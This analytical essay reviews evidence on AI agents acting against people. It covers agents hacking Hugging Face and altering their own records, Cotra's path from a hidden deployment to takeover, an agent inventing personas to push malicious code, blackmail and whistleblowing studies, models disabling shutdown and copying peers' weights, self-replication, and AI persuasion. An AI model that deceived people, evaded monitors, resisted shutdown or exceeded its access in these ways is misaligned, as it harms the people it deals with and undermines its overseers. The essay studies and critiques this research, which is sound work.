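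METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered telling people what was happening, and none in which one did. One agent decided that it was not its task to report exposed login details. Others saw no obvious way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

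The agents tried much harder to deceive the scorer they had imagined. At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied were clearly interested in altering the records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain altered records. All the alterations METR found were small tests. The agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, which would have revealed what they were doing to anyone who read it. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR reports that agents changed outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

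METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by people, which limits what the incident shows about conflict. The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and harmed another company, but they seem to have paid little attention to the people who might stop them. They acted on the incentive to avoid discovery described in the worked example, but they directed this at automated checks, the only observer they expected to affect their result.

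Thorstad's distinction between pursuing something and pursuing it to a catastrophic degree also fits this case. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier work seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to the test, although its run ended soon afterwards. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents sought control of Hugging Face for its own sake. But no agent had to choose between passing the test and doing catastrophic harm, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

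OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from misbehaving peers all at once. It later repeated the test with the instructions and software of its public coding product, and in preliminary experiments agents tried to compromise outside systems less than 1% as often. If this result holds up, the agents had no fixed drive to break out, and ordinary instructions can greatly change their behaviour. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and METR did not check them. The circumstances may be less rare than OpenAI suggests, since Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. METR adds that agents at other companies had improvised message boards too.

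### How reliable the investigation is

Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, though OpenAI had first planned for two days. During their second visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, and METR estimates that the final collection covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

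OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the review. None covered how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of both. The agreement covered events from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that later period as the one reviewed. OpenAI could remove anything not already public. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It also acknowledged that it wanted companies to remain willing to invite investigators, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

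The most unusual weakness is that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to read the transcripts. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked samples of it. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. METR warned, as Platformer pointed out, that the model might even have lied to the investigators. METR noticed no such lie but is not confident that it would have.

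These problems affect the claims about motives more than the findings about messages. METR could count messages with ordinary search methods, and it traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. The claims about motives depend more on the model's judgement, and also on the agents' written reasoning, which may not show what caused their behaviour. If the model was too charitable, the agents may have been more deceptive towards people than METR reports.

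The history before July may also need revision. In September, *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly roundup of AI news on LessWrong, reported an earlier "Wiki Incident" that OpenAI had decided not to disclose, and said it significantly changes how we should understand the timeline.

### Cotra's path from cheating to takeover

Writing for herself, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion than METR's report. She compared the incident with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that begins with the takeover of an AI company.

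In the first part of her path, agents set up a hidden deployment, which consists of copies that run inside the company without its knowledge. They interfere with the systems meant to find them. The company keeps supplying computing power and building better models, which the hidden agents recruit and try to make loyal to the group. As the company hands over more of its work, the group gradually gains control of the company's operations and of the AI systems it builds next. By then governments and armed forces may depend on those systems, which could let the group seize power by force.

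*Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover* quotes Cotra's original wording, in which she mentioned rapid progress over the next six months and doubted that another warning would come in time. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months. In an explanation added on 30 August, she said she expects leading agents to be able to set up a hidden deployment within six months, but that the later steps would take longer.

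Cotra's "50%" is an impression, not a measurement. She bases it on several changes: many more agents took part, they cooperated, their plans were more ambitious and lasted longer, and they were more deceptive. Nobody knows how much further any of these would have to go before a takeover became possible, or whether they will keep changing at the same rate. The later steps also depend on what companies and governments do, and we can learn little about that by comparing two kinds of cheating.

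A more specific difficulty is that the agents did not seem interested in deceiving people. Cotra accepts that they were not trying very hard to be secretive, but argues that they could easily have been secretive if they had been worried about human investigators instead of a scorer. They may have had the ability, but a hidden deployment also needs agents that want to stay hidden from people for a long time. One reader suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to finish a task. This is a fair description of what METR found, but it is only partly reassuring, because according to the argument from instrumental goals, trying to finish a task is exactly what may lead an agent to deceive people.

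Other readers asked why OpenAI had not run the test on computers with no outside connections. Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack, and OpenAI has since begun to strengthen it. But OpenAI already believed that the agents were isolated, and companies cannot disconnect agents whose work requires the internet or contact with other agents. Cotra is mainly concerned about agents that a company has trusted with its own work.

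The way the attack ended supports both sides. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face removed the remaining agents' access the next day. Agents that depend on their opponent to keep running are easy to stop, at least once someone notices them.

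OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, by which time agents had gained full control of one of its research computing clusters. On the same day, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain high-level access to the package store. This resembles the part of Cotra's path in which newer models build on older ones' work. However, OpenAI does not suggest that the earlier agents left the material for that purpose, and its monitoring raised an alarm that day. Some agents, including the founder of the board, did deliberately pass on their work before their runs ended, but METR's examples are notes about how to cheat on the test, with no plan for continuing after the test.

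## What controlled tests show about AI systems contacting people and other systems

Researchers running a test can decide what an agent is told, repeat the test many times and change one detail at a time. Nobody could do this with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. But researchers lose control of some tests, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, discovered in the same month.

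### Agents on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of two "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that agents try to break into. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. It gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the most the models could do. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people.

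In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, which it seems to have wrongly believed was connected to its task. A maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the maintainers, invented several people and used them to press for approval. *Incident Report*, by the software developer Willison (2026), reproduces part of AISI's technical account, including a summary of the agent's reasoning. After someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent planned to time a supporting comment from one of its invented people so that it would look independent. A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

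Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, but a model that misbehaved in almost 7% of runs would still have a 5% chance of getting through 44 without an incident. The runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort, so 21% is a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do elsewhere.

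The agents made contact to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Based on the earlier worked example, we would expect unsanctioned contact to be most attractive in this situation, but agents in other runs also made such contact even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI accepts that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. Willison was not at all surprised by the attacks on real targets, because the agents had internet access and no filters. This is a fair criticism of the precautions, but removing a filter only makes an action possible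 and doesn't explain why a model attempts it.

It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 knew that it was dealing with real people. Schneier on Security notes that the models seemed at one point to recognise that they were using the "real GitHub", the website that hosts the project, while AISI calls the evidence mixed. An agent that thinks everyone it meets is part of an exercise may readily deceive them, as if playing a game. If Mythos 5 knew that the maintainer was real, the case closely fits the argument for conflict, because the agent sought something, a person refused, and the agent tried to get round the refusal.

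Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day as AISI.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Before these incidents, the best-known evidence of an AI acting against people came from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers gave a model access to the email of a fictional company. The model could learn from the messages that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the replacement was called off. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers (Willison, *Agentic Misalignment*), and VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of up to 96%.

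When the researchers removed both the threat to the model and the conflict with its goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. The models therefore weren't blackmailing people just because they had found a secret. Telling the models not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it, which is a reason to doubt that clearer instructions alone would have prevented everything that happened in AISI's tests.

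These results come from older models. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic claims perfect scores on this kind of test for its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards. A perfect score could mean that a model has learned not to coerce people, or only that it has learned how to behave in scenarios like the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* gives an example of the second. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas resembling the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very unlike its training.

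Anthropic got the same improvement on the test with a much smaller set of examples. These resembled the test less, and the AI in them did not face the dilemma itself. This approach seems more promising, because a model that improves on a test it has not practised for has probably learned something more general. However, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is newer than its Haiku 4.5, still invented people to deceive a maintainer.

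*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in advanced models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. A model that assists fraud is too obedient to the people it works for, while one that coaches whistleblowers may be acting against them.

### Models that report wrongdoing

Some models have gone further and reported their users. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it control of a computer and told it to take initiative. The model often locked the users out or sent evidence to journalists and law enforcement. The users had not approved these messages, so they count as unsanctioned contact.

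Whether such contact is against human interests depends on whose interests we mean. If a company is falsifying drug trials, a report harms the company and may save patients. The AI would be siding with some people against others, which doesn't fit the argument for conflict, where people are on one side and the AI is on the other. The instruction to take initiative also matters, because the model could reasonably have read it as permission to do more than usual.

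The main argument against letting agents report people is that the agents would make mistakes. Suppose 100 out of 20,000 companies are committing serious fraud, and each company has an agent. If the agents report 90% of the real frauds and wrongly report 1% of the innocent companies, they would make 90 correct reports and 199 false ones, so about 69% of the reports would accuse innocent people. An agent often sees only part of a company's records, and someone who wanted to harm a rival could plant evidence for it to find, as researchers always do in tests.

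These figures are invented, and human whistleblowers make mistakes too. But a person who reports an employer can usually investigate first, answer questions afterwards and be penalized for lying. A company could give an agent safer options, such as raising concerns with a named person inside the company, or refusing to continue and explaining why. These options would not help if that person were committing the fraud, so an agent that never contacts outsiders is safer for its operators than for everyone else.

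### Protecting other models

In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested how AI models treat other AI models. They gave seven models routine tasks that would lead to another AI being shut down. In one task, the model had to delete the files on a server that was about to be retired, and found that they included another AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the group that did the research, reports that some models copied the weights to another server instead.

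The researchers call this "peer preservation" and looked for four forms of it: inflating a peer's scores to help it pass an evaluation, disabling the shutdown process, copying weights to safety, and behaving well only when the models seemed to be watched. All seven models showed at least some of these behaviors, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompts did not mention peer preservation and that the models learned about their relationship with the peer from documents they came across.

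The researchers varied whether the documents described a peer the model had worked well with or one it had clashed with. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown process in up to 95% of trials and copied weights in up to 97% when the peer was one it had worked well with. Models protected peers they had clashed with much less often, but still sometimes did.

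The researchers also compared models that were alone with models that had a peer. Gemini 3 Pro rarely disabled its own shutdown when alone, but did so 31% of the time when it had a peer. Dietrich, whose account is second-hand, reports a much larger increase for Gemini 3 Flash, from 2.3% to nearly 100%. Gemini 3 Flash's written reasoning included the justification that its peer would lose a collaborator if it were shut down.

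To show that the models cared about peers in particular, the researchers would need another comparison. They could replace the weights with something else that is hard to recover, such as the only copy of a medical database, and see whether the models saved that too. If they did so just as often, the models might be generally reluctant to destroy valuable things. This would still be a problem when people have ordered the deletion, but it would not suggest that AIs were taking sides against people.

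Peer preservation also does not fit the main argument very well, because the models undermined their assigned task with no obvious benefit to themselves. The role-play view plausibly explains this, since the models had read about their past dealings with the peer. Berkeley RDI uses "peer preservation" only to describe behaviour and makes no claim about intent, though it also says that models can develop goals of their own.

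Whatever the motive, the behaviour could weaken a common safety measure. Drexler proposes having AI systems look for faults in one another's work, which assumes that they will report what they find. Dietrich is developing a system in which several models assess political statements and another model reviews their assessments. The reviewer can now see which model wrote each assessment, but Dietrich plans to hide the names. He has not yet tested whether this helps, though he could easily compare the reviewer's decisions with the names shown and hidden.

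Unlike the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 generally refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer should be able to appeal. Dietrich points out that an open refusal lets people consider the objection and then change their instructions or insist, while secret sabotage takes that choice away. But people who need to shut down a dangerous system quickly would not want to depend on a model that might refuse.

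### Spreading to other machines

A model that copied itself to outside computers would extend its reach and become much harder to shut down. AISI has tested whether agents can complete the steps this would require, such as obtaining computing power and installing a copy of a model on it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success rates on these self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that success in these controlled tests does not mean a model could replicate itself in the real world.

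One reason for caution is that real replication requires several successes in a row. Suppose it has four stages and an agent has a 60% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all four is:

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

If the agent can try ten times, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 75%. But people and software monitor real computer systems for intruders. If each failed attempt has a 20% chance of raising an alarm that stops the agent for good, its chance of ever succeeding is about 43%, even with no other limit on attempts. Better monitoring could therefore offset some of the improvement in ability. These stages and figures are invented, and a real agent might find some stages much harder than others.

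The tests also can't show whether a model would try to replicate itself on its own, because the researchers ask it to. AISI's incident in July offers a little evidence. The agents had open internet access and were willing to deceive people, but none tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems. Escaping would not obviously have helped them with the challenge, so we would expect the same from agents pursuing only the task. We can't infer from this what they would have done if escape had been useful.

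### Winning people over

An agent that needs someone's permission, money or help has to be able to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade by providing information. They offered most of the human groups cash prizes, and let the debaters among the human persuaders choose the topics and prepare in advance.

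The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics. The AI systems moved opinion further than any of these groups did.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
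| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead but did not close it, and none of the 275 people in these comparisons reliably did better than the AI.

Speed seems to account for most of the lead. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted each group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell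 when a partner was giving them false information.

In the fourth experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The fading is reassuring about an agent that would need people's support for years, but much less so about one that needs a single approval. A person who grants access after a ten-minute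 conversation may regret it the next day, when the agent already has the access it needed.

A modest advantage in persuasion could also matter more when an agent has to win over several people. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. If an agent needed three votes from five opponents who decide independently, it would succeed about 16% of the time if it converted 30% of opponents, and about 46% of the time if it converted 48%.

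Real committees would probably be harder to persuade than the people in this study. The participants had little at stake in what they said about a policy, and the donors were giving away part of a small bonus. People protecting a computer system have a reason to be suspicious, can ask colleagues for advice and may have rules they cannot waive. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive was not persuaded, even by several people who seemed to agree with one another. The study also covers only text. Someone speaking face to face can build trust in ways that text does not allow, though many agents would deal with people mainly through text.

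### Whether the scenarios prove anything

The most detailed criticism of tests like these comes from within AISI, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected such anecdotes without asking how often apt combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see.

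In 2023, people widely reported that GPT-4 had hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a test meant to block computer programs. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. The story may show that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but it doesn't show that the model would have looked for a person to deceive on its own.

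They also object that many studies lack a suitable comparison. A model told to achieve a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down may sometimes disobey the second instruction. But it might waver just as often between two conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If so, the shutdown experiment would have measured confusion over conflicting instructions and given no evidence of a desire to survive.

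The blackmail study is one of the main studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticize. The study acknowledges that its scenario left the model no other way to achieve its goal and put it under strong pressure. Such a scenario can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues also think that researchers too readily describe models as "pretending" or acting "willingly". Like supporters of the role-play view, they note that a model may only be playing a part.

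The blackmail study is less open to the objection about missing comparisons than to the objection about contrived scenarios. The models mostly behaved well when there was no threat or conflict, so the researchers showed that these pressures changed the models' behaviour. They did not show how often real companies would create such pressures, but the circumstances are not far-fetched, because companies do replace models and their email contains secrets.

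Newer research meets more of these demands. The peer-preservation researchers did not ask for the behaviour, compared different relationships and counted how often each behaviour occurred. Dietrich suggests running the same task with and without signs that someone is watching. This would test whether a model behaves differently when unobserved, without relying on what it writes about its reasons. In the persuasion study, which comes closest to meeting the demands, the researchers registered their plans in advance and included a control conversation on a neutral topic. Summerfield and Hackenburg worked on both that study and the critique.

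The complaint about contrived scenarios applies less to AISI's live-internet runs, because nobody designed them to tempt an agent into deceiving a stranger. They still have some of the weaknesses that Summerfield and colleagues describe. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI called the attacks "unprompted". Nobody asked for these attacks, but AISI had told the agents to break into a network and in some runs had mistakenly made the task look impossible. To find out what caused the behaviour, researchers could repeat the challenge in a simulated copy of the internet, changing only whether the challenge has a solution or whether the instructions forbid deception.

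The comment that Mythos 5 timed to look independent is the hardest evidence for critics to explain away. A model that gets a fact wrong may mislead people by accident, but it is hard to see how a model could accidentally post a seemingly independent comment at a convincing moment. The agent may have been playing a hacker, since that was more or less its assignment. Even then, it deceived the maintainer, though this may tell us little about what the same model would do as an office assistant.

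### Ability and inclination

Summerfield and colleagues distinguish what a model can do (its capability) from what it tends to do (its propensity). Each test above measures one or the other, so the tests provide evidence about different steps in the argument that an AI seeking contact could conflict with human interests.

| Tests | What they mainly measure | Step of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's live-internet runs | Inclination | Whether agents seek contact (step 2) and get round people who object (step 4) |
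| Blackmail scenarios | Inclination under pressure | Whether agents get round people who object (step 4) |
| Reporting of wrongdoing | Inclination when told to take initiative | Whether people would object (step 3) |
| Peer preservation | Inclination | Whether agents get round people (step 4), though not for the reason the argument gives |
| Self-replication | Ability | Whether a powerful agent would succeed (step 5) |
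| Persuasion | Ability | Whether people are a useful resource (step 1) and whether an agent would succeed (step 5) |

The evidence that AI systems can persuade people is stronger than the evidence that they can copy themselves, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on real people, while AISI tested self-replication only in controlled conditions. Neither ability comes close to showing that an agent could disempower humanity. Evidence of what models are inclined to do is more varied, because changing the instructions, training or task difficulty can greatly affect their behavior.

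The highest figures for inclination and ability often come from different models in different situations, so researchers cannot simply combine them. Gemini 3 Pro copied a trusted peer's weights in up to 97% of trials, but in a setting that allowed it to, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the most money because researchers had asked it to. AISI's live-internet runs are the only tests here that examined inclination and ability together on people who had not agreed to take part. Mythos 5 was inclined to deceive a maintainer and had more than a day to do it, but the maintainer still turned it down.
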